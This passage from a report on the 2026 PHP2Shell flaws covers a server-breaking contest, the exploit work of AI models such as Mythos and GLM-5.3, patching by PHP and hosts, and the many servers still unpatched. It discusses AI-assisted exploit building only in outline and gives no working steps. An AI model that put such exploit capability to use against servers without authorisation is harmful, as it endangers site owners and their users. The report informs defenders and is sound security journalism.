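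Even a large gap between the models would not show that the gap caused the small number of break-ins. Hacktron offers another explanation, that criminals find it hard to turn stolen data into money. The firewall attackers also avoided the step where GLM-5.3 failed by choosing a product whose software they could obtain and study in their own laboratory, which left far less to work out remotely. Skilled people can pick targets that suit their tools, and a test with a fixed target doesn't measure that.

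A public contest at about the same time gave a different impression. Someone using the name cloudlandsdev put a vulnerable PHP server online with the key to a Bitcoin prize on it, to see whether anyone could exploit the flaws in practice. Donations raised the prize from about $500 to $2,021. A hacker called KillaBoi broke in on 25 October, about 19 hours after the contest began, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bitcoin reward offered to anyone who could break into an unpatched server*. The key on the server did not match the advertised prize address.

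Breaking in was easier than the nineteen hours suggest, because for roughly the first ten the server showed only a fixed page that never used the vulnerable part of PHP. After that, it kept crashing because so many people were attacking it. Hacktron also took part, using Mythos, which got an exploit working on its own similar server in under two hours but never on the overloaded original. The contest showed that someone among many volunteers could break into one unusual server within a day. An attacker who wants to break into thousands of websites has to adapt the exploit to each kind of server.

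A better exploit could remove much of that work. The security firm Trail of Bits has built one but has not released it. Its chief executive calls it "production-grade" and says it works on ordinary busy servers with their normal protections switched on. The flaws are now public, but as far as anyone knows, only a few people have a reliable way of using them against many sites.

### Servers that nobody has updated

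The PHP project fixed the four versions it still supported. When the flaws became public, nearly 73% of PHP installations were running unsupported versions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding* (2026), and about 7.7% of PHP sites were on version 5, which lost support in 2018. The project also published minimal fixes for three unsupported versions, mainly for people who can build PHP from source code. Owners of sites on older versions had to upgrade, which can break an old website, or find someone else to write a fix.

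Some hosting companies fixed the flaws for their customers. OVHcloud wrote its own patches for the eight PHP versions on its platform that had no official one and installed them on its 5,000 servers, so the owners of neglected websites there didn't have to do anything. Small businesses that run their own servers have no such help, and neither do most people who own devices with PHP built in. By 28 October the Dutch cyber security agency was tracking 757 products that might contain the flaws. It had confirmed 218 as vulnerable and was still investigating 354.

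In the first week, the number of vulnerable machines that Wiz could see on the internet fell by about 67%, but nearly half of the organisations affected at the start still had at least one vulnerable machine. On 19 November, Cybernews' *PHP won’t let admins catch a break* (2026) reported an estimate from Censys, a company that scans the internet, that PHP2Shell had exposed over 50 million servers and that more than half remained unpatched. Such scans are rough because many Linux distributions add a fix without changing PHP's version number, so a safe server can look vulnerable, and other servers don't reveal their version.

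On the same day, PHP released patches for more critical flaws and warned that some were as dangerous as PHP2Shell. The newest version alone received fixes for 18 of them, according to Cybernews' *PHP releases emergency patches for critical remote code execution flaws*. Administrators who had worked through the night in October had to update again four weeks later.

Hacktron expects the gap between open-weight and leading models to narrow. Many servers without the October patch run PHP versions that will never receive an official fix, so they are likely to still have the flaws when an open-weight model can adapt the exploit.
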